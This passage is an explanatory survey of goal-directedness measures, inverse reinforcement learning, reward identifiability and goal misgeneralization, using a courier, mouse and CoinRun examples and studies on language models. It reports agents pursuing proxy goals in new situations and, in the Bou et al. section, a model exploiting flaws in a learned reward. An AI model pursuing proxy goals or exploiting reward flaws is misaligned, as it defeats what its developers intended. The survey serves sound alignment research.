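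### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a goal helps to predict behaviour instead of choosing between two kinds of system. Under its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), behaviour is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the system is optimising that function.

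A utility function alone does not say how competent the agent is. For each level of average utility that an agent could earn, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that earns it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single decision, these policies are those of the noisy-choice model, with β setting the competence. If the agent chooses among *n* options with policy π, then

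$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(a) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here π_β(*a*) is the probability the noisy-choice model gives to the action the agent takes, and 1/*n* is the probability from guessing uniformly at random. For a task with several steps, the procedure works backwards from the last step and adds up the gains over all the decisions. It adjusts β until the model's average utility matches the agent's.

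Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The noisy-choice model gives odds of exp(2β) that the mouse goes towards the cheese, which match the actual odds of 4 to 1 when β is about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Assigning each side a probability of 1/2 gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it scores the same, because β can be negative and the measure doesn't distinguish between maximising and minimising the utility.

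Suppose instead that the mouse does not care about cheese and turns at random. Both turns then have equal utility, so the model predicts even odds whatever β is, and MEG is zero. A mouse that likes cheese but moves at random for some other reason also scores zero, as does a clockwork toy that turns left and right at random. MEG does not distinguish these three cases, but predicting the next turn does not require it, since the odds are even in all of them. An indifferent mouse that always turns left also scores zero for this goal. Its habit makes its turns perfectly predictable, but the goal does not help predict them.

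An agent can also be indifferent between only some of its options. The courier, for example, might be at a corner one block west and one block south of the office, with four directions to choose from. East and north are equally good, so the best prediction based on the goal assigns each a probability of 1/2. This yields a gain of log 4 − log 2, or 0.69, out of a possible 1.39. The gain is the same whether the courier tosses a coin between east and north or always goes east.

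Tossing a coin is the only optimal policy for the driver with no memory, but it is indistinguishable from blind guessing, so its MEG is zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a system has no goal, as MacDermott and colleagues emphasise.

They also tried the measure on an agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four did, because success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it when there are more ways to succeed. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, and those scores stayed between 32 and 36. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true one. If the agent really did want any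 of the four squares, that narrower goal would be a bad basis for predicting what it would do if the nearest ones were blocked.

Mistakes can lower the score sharply. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time had a MEG of only 2.4 for the environment's reward. This is probably because the noisy-choice model assigns lower probability to mistakes that lose more reward, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random next to the cliff as anywhere else.

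MEG is closer to a measure of compression than of forecasting, because the observer fits β, and sometimes the utility function, to the same behaviour that the score covers. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead to different parts of the environment. To test forecasting, an observer could fit the courier's goal and β to its behaviour on ordinary days, predict its route on days with roadworks, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than predictions from a device description based on the same ordinary days.

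### The dispute over objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first premise is that the result depends on how the observer models the situation. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole depends on how we formalise its choices. They also consider a maze with no cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any goal the agent cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese.

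Neither example seriously undermines MEG as a measure of predictive gain. If every move leads to the same utility, the score is zero, which is correct because the goal doesn't help predict the mouse. But the premise is sound, and MacDermott and colleagues give a better example. If the observer allows utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

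The next premise is that we can always add one more condition to a goal, and the behaviour might fit both versions. This generalises the question of what a mouse running to cheese really wants. Someone predicting the behaviour can reply that the choice between the versions affects forecasts only if they lead to different predictions in some situation. An experimenter can then try to create that situation, for instance by replacing the cheese with cream cheese.

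Rajcic and Søgaard also object that measures like MEG treat the rest of the world as unresponsive to the agent. When two mice compete for the same cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the other mouse has to reason about its rival's reasoning, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it does not show that there is nothing to measure. People manage to predict one another even though, according to evidence Rajcic and Søgaard cite, they reason only two or three levels deep about each other.

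Their remaining premise is that looking inside the system does not solve the problem. Different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on things outside the agent, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify each network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

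This experiment is weak evidence about larger models because it used raw weights from very simple networks. Gilg and colleagues, who studied a large language model's activity instead, did find a pattern that tracked preferences. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes the opposite position to Rajcic and Søgaard, and proposes tests based on interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those that store information about them.

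Rajcic and Søgaard combine these premises with Dennett's view that several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well. They conclude that a score reveals only a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. The best reply is to accept this but deny that it makes the score a matter of opinion. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but people who agree on that will get the same number. Similarly, observers who agree on the outcomes, the options, the rival description and the scoring rule should agree on how much a goal improves predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

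One proposal is to observe agents in realistic simulations, where researchers can see how persistently an agent acts or how it responds to norms without first deciding what its goals are. Its proponents acknowledge that people will keep finding new uses for language-model agents, so a simulation of today's uses may not be relevant later.

The dispute matters more for comparing systems than for predicting a single system. MacDermott and colleagues hope that companies and researchers will use measures like theirs to track goal-directedness in language models. A ranking of models could change with the outcomes chosen, so a company publishing such a score would also have to say which outcomes it used.

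## Inferring a goal from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning

Measures such as MEG mostly score a goal that someone has already proposed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a goal from an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent behaves optimally and asked which reward functions would make its behaviour optimal.

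Suppose that the reward depends only on the situation the agent reaches, so that a list *R*, with one number for each situation, describes it completely. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's answer. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

P_π and P_a are tables of the probability of moving from each situation to every other, P_π when the agent follows its policy and P_a when it takes action *a*. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it follows its policy. The inequality therefore holds when the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

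Each observed choice limits what *R* can be. If the courier turns east at a corner, for example, its rewards must make east at least as good as the other directions. Many reward functions usually satisfy all the limits. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a computer can find efficiently. This gives a single answer, but the reward function with the widest margin need not be the agent's real goal.

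### Maximum entropy IRL

These inequalities are too strict for an agent that makes mistakes, because one mistake can rule out its true reward function. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) avoided this by applying the noisy-choice model to whole paths. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a later version of the method as the most popular form of IRL at the time.

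The observer first chooses some features of a path, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. A path's reward is θ·*f*, where *f* lists how much of each feature the path contains and θ lists the weights that the observer wants to infer. Ziebart and colleagues look for a probability distribution over paths whose average features match those of the agent's recorded paths. Many distributions do, so they take the most random one, because any other would favour some paths for reasons that have nothing to do with the features. That distribution is

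$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_{\text{path}})}{Z(\theta)}$$

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·*f*) over all possible paths. The weights come from a repeated calculation:

1. The observer averages the features of the recorded paths and picks any starting weights.
2. Working backwards from the destination, a program adds up exp(reward) over all the ways to finish the trip from each place. An action's probability is its share of that sum.
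3. Working forwards from the start, the program uses these probabilities to calculate how often the agent would visit each place, and so how much of each feature to expect.
4. The program raises the weight of every feature that is more common in the recorded paths than expected and lowers the weight of every feature that is less common. It then returns to step 2, and stops when the recorded and expected features match.

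The backward and forward passes save the program from listing every path, which would be impossible for a whole city because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length.

Suppose an observer knows that the courier earns 10 for a parcel delivered on time and 4 for a late one, and wants to find *w*. On ten days when the battery was low, the courier recharged first on seven. Recharging first earns 4 + *w*, and delivering first earns 10. If the observer starts with *w* = 6, the two options are equal and the expected rate of recharging is 50%. The recorded rate is 70%, so the observer raises *w*. The rates match when exp(*w* − 6) = 7/3, which gives a *w* of about 6.85.

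Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data and 22 features of roads and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted routes covered 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for the fastest routes. They matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest routes. An alternative method, which applied the noisy-choice model at each junction and so counted similar routes differently, covered 77.3% of the distance.

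This is real forecasting, because the test trips were not used to fit the weights. But they came from the same drivers and city as the training trips, and the observer was told the destination, which is often the part of a goal we most want to know.

### Different rewards that fit the same deliveries

Suppose the courier's battery was full every time the observer watched it. No route would run the battery down, so every route's reward includes *w*. The factor exp(*w*) then appears in the numerator of the formula and in every term of Z(θ), so it cancels. In step 4, the recorded and expected amounts of "the battery did not run out" are both 1 whatever *w* is, so the program never changes the value it started with. If one observer starts with *w* at 0 and another starts with it at 50, they will keep those values and predict the deliveries equally well, however many trips with a full battery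 they watch.

Other reward functions also fit the deliveries. If every outcome is worth zero, all routes are optimal, including the ones the courier takes, so an observer who assumes only that the agent behaves optimally can never rule this explanation out. The noisy-choice model does rule it out, because under that model a courier with zero reward everywhere would wander at random.

Doubling every reward also leaves the best routes unchanged. An optimal courier would behave the same way if its parcels were worth 20 and 8 and its battery 2*w*. If the courier makes mistakes, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell which was doubled.

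A less obvious possibility is that the courier gets bonuses for making progress. Imagine that it earns 1 point for every block that takes it closer to the office and loses 1 for every block that takes it further away. It starts six blocks away, so the bonuses add up to 6 on any route that reaches the office. A detour earns nothing extra, because the robot loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back. Skalse and Abate give the general form of such bonuses, known as potential shaping:

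$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function Φ assigns a number to every situation, here minus the number of blocks left, and *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the action *a*. The factor γ adjusts the bonuses so that they still cancel when later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding these bonuses leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

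### Which ambiguities matter for prediction

Someone who only wants to predict the courier can ignore the difference between two reward functions if they lead to the same behaviour wherever the prediction has to hold. Progress bonuses leave behaviour unchanged in every town, as long as the courier's γ stays the same. Skalse and Abate describe another change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. It can be safely ignored only while the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of each action's results) stay the same.

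Suppose a drawbridge on the courier's route is open to traffic half the time. A reward of 2 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed averages 1, as does a reward of 1 in both cases, so the courier will behave the same way under either reward function. If the bridge is repaired and is then open nine times out of ten, the averages become 1.8 and 1, and the courier might cross it under one reward function and avoid it under the other.

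Redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible event by any amount, because an event with a probability of zero adds nothing to the average. The observer therefore can't find *w* from trips with a full battery, since the battery never runs out on those trips and any value of *w* fits.

| Change to the courier's reward function | Best actions in the same environment | Best actions in a different environment |
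|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | Same | Same |
| Add progress bonuses | Same | Same if γ is the same |
| Move reward between the bridge being open and closed, with the same average | Same | May differ |
| Change *w* when the battery never runs low | Same | May differ |
| Make a poor route slightly less poor | Same | May differ |
| Set every reward to zero | All actions become equally good | All actions become equally good |

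Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same noisy-choice policy exactly when they differ only by progress bonuses and redistribution. If the noisy-choice model is correct, an observer with enough data can therefore rank all the policies in that environment from best to worst. For example, an agent that occasionally takes the second-best route and hardly ever takes the third shows that it prefers the second to the third. If the agent never makes mistakes, the observer learns only that its chosen route is at least as good as the others.

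The goal of a perfect agent with a fixed habit is even harder to infer. If the courier always drives east first, an observer can't tell whether going north first would have been just as good. If a new environment's dynamics differ even slightly, the best actions under the inferred reward function are no longer guaranteed to be the best under the agent's true one.

### Choosing the environments

An observer who can change the environment may learn much more. Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two parts. Representational ambiguity comes from how we write rewards down. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same preferences in different units, so no experiment could distinguish them, and a predictor doesn't need to. They also include the zero reward here, because an agent with zero reward might do anything. Experimental ambiguity means that the behaviour observed so far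 fits reward functions with different consequences, such as those with different values of *w*.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any dynamics for a fixed set of situations and actions can eliminate experimental ambiguity, and that the number of environments needed is small, growing only logarithmically. Each environment adds inequalities, and only reward functions that satisfy all of them remain possible. If the observer must choose from a limited list of environments, repeatedly picking the one that looks most informative comes close to the best possible result.

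To find *w*, the courier's owner could vary the chance *p* that the battery runs out after the delivery. Delivering first has an expected reward of 10 + (1 − *p*)*w*, and recharging first has an expected reward of 4 + *w*, so recharging first is better when *pw* is more than 6. If the courier switches to recharging first once *p* passes 0.5, then *w* is 12. By halving the range of *p* in each trial, the owner can locate the switch to within about 0.001 in ten trials. If the courier never switches, even at *p* = 1, then *w* is at most 6. The owner can then move the charger so that recharging first is less likely to make the parcel late.

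This depends on the courier knowing *p* and choosing optimally. The result also depends on the values 10 and 4, since the experiment shows only that keeping the battery charged is worth twice the difference between an on-time and a late parcel. That ratio is enough to predict what the courier will do.

Amin and Singh assume that rewards depend only on the situation the agent reaches, which rules out most progress bonuses. With the more general rewards that Skalse and Abate use, no change of dynamics can rule out progress bonuses, but these bonuses don't change which behaviour is optimal. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also resolved the ambiguity for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Their method requires observing agents with the same reward function either under two different values of γ or in sufficiently different environments.

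Observers often can't choose the environment. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a machine that must act for a person in a series of tasks. The person's own rewards stay the same, and each task adds a known reward. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy is worse than the person's best by more than a tolerance ε, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The same mathematics applies to a person trying to predict a machine.

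The machine can find the person's rewards to within ε after a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε) if it chooses the tasks, but it may never find them if someone else does. In the extreme case where the same task comes up every day, the machine learns nothing more about the rewards after the first demonstration, though it can do well by copying that demonstration.

Amin and colleagues' algorithm can still limit the number of mistakes. It keeps a region containing every reward function that could be right and acts as if the one at the centre were true. Each mistake rules out the half of the region on one side of the centre. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around what is left. With two unknown rewards, this shrinks the region's volume by at least 15% per mistake, and with 20 unknown rewards by at least 2.4%. For *d* unknown rewards, the number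 of mistakes is at most proportional to *d*² log(*d*/ε).

This limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. An observer might predict the courier perfectly for years and then be wrong on the first day its battery is low.

### Separating the goal from the mistakes

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions, whether perfectly or with random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They represent an agent as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and mistakes, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

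Even an observer who knows the whole policy and the whole environment can't work out the reward function. Any reward function fits if we combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Here are three explanations of the courier that fit everything it does:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces these routes whatever it wants.
- It wants to do exactly what it does in each situation, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
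- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and it always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

We can also reverse the goal in any sensible explanation and still account for the behaviour, if we assume the agent is consistently bad at getting what it wants. For example, the courier might want its parcels to be late and its battery to die, but consistently choose actions that prevent both.

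Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour doesn't rule out the three strange explanations, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three strange explanations consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing a sensible explanation takes only two minus signs, so it hardly changes the length.

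Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to describe the agent's mistakes in detail. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers, which are irrelevant to the value of goods, changed how much those people would pay for them. A full explanation would need to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, but the proof that simplicity can't exclude the upside-down explanation doesn't depend on it.

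This ambiguity matters to an observer who wants to help the courier get what it wants, because they need to know whether it loves or hates late parcels. It doesn't affect prediction as long as the observer keeps the goal and the planner together, because both explanations produce the same policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows that policy and can predict every action from it.

This problem affects prediction when part of the policy is unknown or a mistake might be corrected. For example, a courier with a low *w* and one with a high *w* but a stuck gauge would both go past the charger, but once someone repairs the gauge, only the one with the high *w* would stop there. If we explain the courier's behaviour by saying that it wants to do exactly what it does, we can't predict what it will do at a junction it has never reached.

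Modest assumptions about rationality can exclude the strangest explanations. Skalse and Abate consider an agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, but whose mistakes needn't follow the exponential formula of the noisy-choice model. They prove that an observer who wrongly assumes that model will still infer a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions in that environment. An upside-down courier doesn't meet these conditions on the agent, since it takes the worst action most often.

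I think this is a good answer to the upside-down courier but not to the stuck gauge. A courier with a stuck gauge and a high *w* usually takes the wrong action when its battery is low, so the assumption fails in the case where the observer needs it. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, will solve the problem. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind. But if Stich is right that we interpret others by comparing them with ourselves, those assumptions may be much less reliable for an agent that learned its behaviour in training.

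The owner could settle the question by fitting a working gauge, but would have to assume that this changes what the courier believes and not what it wants. That assumption seems safe for a gauge, but it is less obviously safe for a language model trained on invented documents, because the extra training could change more than the model's beliefs.

### A slightly wrong model of the agent

Nobody has an exact model of how people or learned agents make mistakes. Skalse and Abate show that a nearly correct model may or may not give a nearly correct reward function, depending on what is wrong with the model.

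A wrong β is fairly harmless only if the observer infers the whole reward function, because the error then multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the earlier example, the observer took the rewards of 10 and 4 as known, assumed β = 1, and found a *w* of 6.85 from seven recharges in ten days. With β = 0.1, the same record gives a *w* of about 14.5. If an on-time parcel later became worth 20, an observer who had assumed β = 1 would expect the courier to recharge on about one low-battery day in 10,000, while one who had assumed β = 0.1 would expect it on 46% of them.

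A wrong γ is more serious. Suppose an empty battery would only affect the courier 20 steps later, and the observer finds that the courier will accept a loss of at most 6 now to prevent it. If the courier's γ is 0.99, *w* is about 7.3. An observer who assumes 0.95 will calculate a *w* of about 16.7 and wrongly predict that the courier would accept an immediate loss of 10 to avoid an empty battery five steps away.

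Skalse and Abate prove that any such error in γ, however small, can be unsafe, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same applies to small errors about the dynamics, such as how often the drawbridge opens. Assuming that the agent is perfectly optimal leaves no room for any error in the model. They also find that none of the three standard models (perfect optimality, noisy choice and maximum causal entropy) is robust to arbitrary small changes in the observed policy.

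These are worst-case results, and the typical error may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who tested many models of human behaviour and found that a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the model improved. Another option is to learn the model of mistakes from data, but Skalse and Abate report that researchers who tried this ran into serious practical difficulties.

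### Recovering rewards from language models

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models, mostly small ones that they trained themselves so that they knew which goal IRL should recover. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They compared text from before and after this training and looked for a reward function that scored the later text higher. The recovered reward functions distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

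They also trained a new copy of the smaller model on its recovered reward function. On a set of test prompts, its chance of producing toxic text was 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after training on the original reward and 12.4% before either round of training. So the recovered reward captured much of what the original training had rewarded, at least for this model. Training on either reward function hardly changed the larger model's toxicity, so its results are less informative.

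Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these reward functions classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. This variety is a problem for prediction, because the model has only one policy and the eight reward functions might give different forecasts for unusual prompts. Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength, because developers can choose the version that suits their purpose.

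In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) represent the ambiguity as a probability distribution over reward functions. They infer it with the Bradley-Terry model from pairs of replies from before and after training, then update it with new pairs over five rounds. The distribution narrowed with each round. A model trained on the average reward function from the first round learned to exploit flaws in that reward, and its replies were repetitive, went off topic or stopped abruptly. Training on reward functions from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one.

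With this method, an observer of the courier would know not to predict what happens when the battery is low, because the distribution over *w* would be as wide after any number of trips with a full battery as it was at the start. Similarly, Bou and colleagues found in their experiments that the uncertainty about a reply's reward rose almost in step with its distance from the replies used for fitting (a correlation of 0.989). However, the distribution covers only the reward functions that the method allows. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and if that is wrong, more data could make the observer confident in a wrong answer.

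The method was also less accurate for a more complicated goal. When Bou and colleagues used helpfulness instead of toxicity, the recovered reward function scored the trained model's reply higher in about 73% of pairs, and increasing the model's size from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters barely improved this. The researchers treated each reply as a single decision, so their experiments don't show whether IRL can recover the goals of an agent that plans over many steps.

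In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to carry out IRL on other agents. A language model writes candidate reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain recorded expert behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, simple grid worlds and tasks on an Android phone, and the resulting rewards were accurate enough to train capable agents. An advantage over a list of weights is that a person can read the code. The courier's owner could check whether a reward function includes a battery term, but if the battery had always been full, functions with and without one would fit the behaviour equally well.

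## Predicting a learned agent in situations it was not trained on

If the courier's battery is always full, its trips give no evidence about *w* to an observer or to the learning algorithm. A courier that values its battery earns the same reward as one that doesn't, so training doesn't favour either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies in every situation that training covers. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one of the two goals when the situations change.

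### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that learned to run to the end of the level in the video game CoinRun instead of collecting the coin. The game's character has to get past enemies and obstacles, and in training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it but still dodged the enemies and obstacles.

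Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability. They say an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in new situations but still behaves more like an agent than a device, as Orseau and colleagues define those terms. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition in a small grid world. A policy that went to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being an agent, compared with 7% for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved.

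The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to reach the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. However, the trained system's critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from them would have expected it to stop at the wall.

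The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with similar training got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, so its success rate may not mean that it wanted the coin, even some of the time.

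### The mouse and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese at random places in a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the better these agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

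Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks in detail. Its training had always put the cheese in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the corner, and occasionally to neither. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a square where the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. Someone who always guessed "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues predicted the choice from three distances:

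- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

These predictions were right in 82.4% of the mazes held back for testing, which cut errors by more than a third. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when the distances were short.

That result is hard to explain with a simple goal. The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the mouse's choice after Mini and colleagues had accounted for the number of steps. A mouse that put fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and preferred to arrive sooner, would care about the number of steps and not about straight lines through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. This describes the mouse well,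 but it took thousands of mazes unlike those in training to find out. Before the mouse's first such maze, an observer could not have estimated how much each distance mattered.

### How often training separates the goals

Developers can reduce the ambiguity by training the agent in situations where the goals require different behaviour. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make their agent collect coins anywhere.

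These percentages don't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze tasks, each with an intended goal and a proxy goal that usually called for the same behaviour. In two of the tasks, agents with standard training misgeneralized unless the goals called for different behaviour in at least about 10% of the training levels. In the third, 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

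Training only approximately maximises reward, so it may not correct an agent that pursues a proxy for the intended goal. This can happen when the two goals require different behaviour only in rare levels. Suppose training stops once the agent's average reward is within 2% of the maximum, and the goals require different behaviour in 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1% of the maximum, so training may stop without correcting it.

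Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a second program to look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and concentrating training on those levels. A mouse that ignored the cheese would get more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that an ideal version of this method produces an agent that does nearly as well as possible under any mix of levels. Agents trained with existing versions usually misgeneralized less than agents trained the standard way, but most versions still failed when levels that distinguish the intended goal from the unintended one were very rare. In a task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the shortfall badly.

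To judge the courier's goal from its good record, an observer would therefore need to know how often training made it choose between delivering and recharging.

### Which goal an agent will learn

An observer who knows that training was ambiguous still has to work out which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, for example because they depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In an experiment consistent with this, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

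Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar attraction in the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked the model to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

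Other cases are harder to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger set of maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Someone who had concluded from the first experiment that agents follow colour would have made many wrong predictions about these agents.

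Brown and Young trained each agent to reach one object, such as a red cross, or first one object and then another. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each agent, they fitted the noisy-choice model to three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations where their training didn't require any.

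Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from each agent's training alone, without observing that agent. Their method represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, that determine how much it values an object. Training on an object raises its value, and raises the values of other objects according to how similarly the network treats them. The method used the same 57 fitted settings, including these similarities, for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted the settings only to agents with one training stage, the method still successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, because goals from the first stage persisted.

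This is the most direct evidence that a training history can help to predict behaviour in new situations. However, Brown and Young used one type of network and one kind of maze, and they had hundreds of related agents to learn from. The courier's owner has only one robot and would have to learn from another source how related agents resemble each other.

### Weak and strong predictability

Brown and Young's predictions are usually right but could be wrong about any particular agent. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer can be certain about from behaviour alone. In most of their analysis, the observer can see the utility the agent is trying to maximise but doesn't know what the agent believes will happen in a new situation. This reverses the usual setup in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct and tries to infer its goal.

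The agent is assumed to behave as if it had a world model, which is a set of equations that each compute one variable from other variables and hidden factors. A belief is any probability that follows from the equations, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. The equations describe how the agent behaves, but its internal mechanism may be quite different.

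An agent is grounded in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision there. Groundedness is a reasonable assumption for an agent with plenty of practice in that environment. The observer must also have seen each decision at least occasionally, or they would not know its effects.

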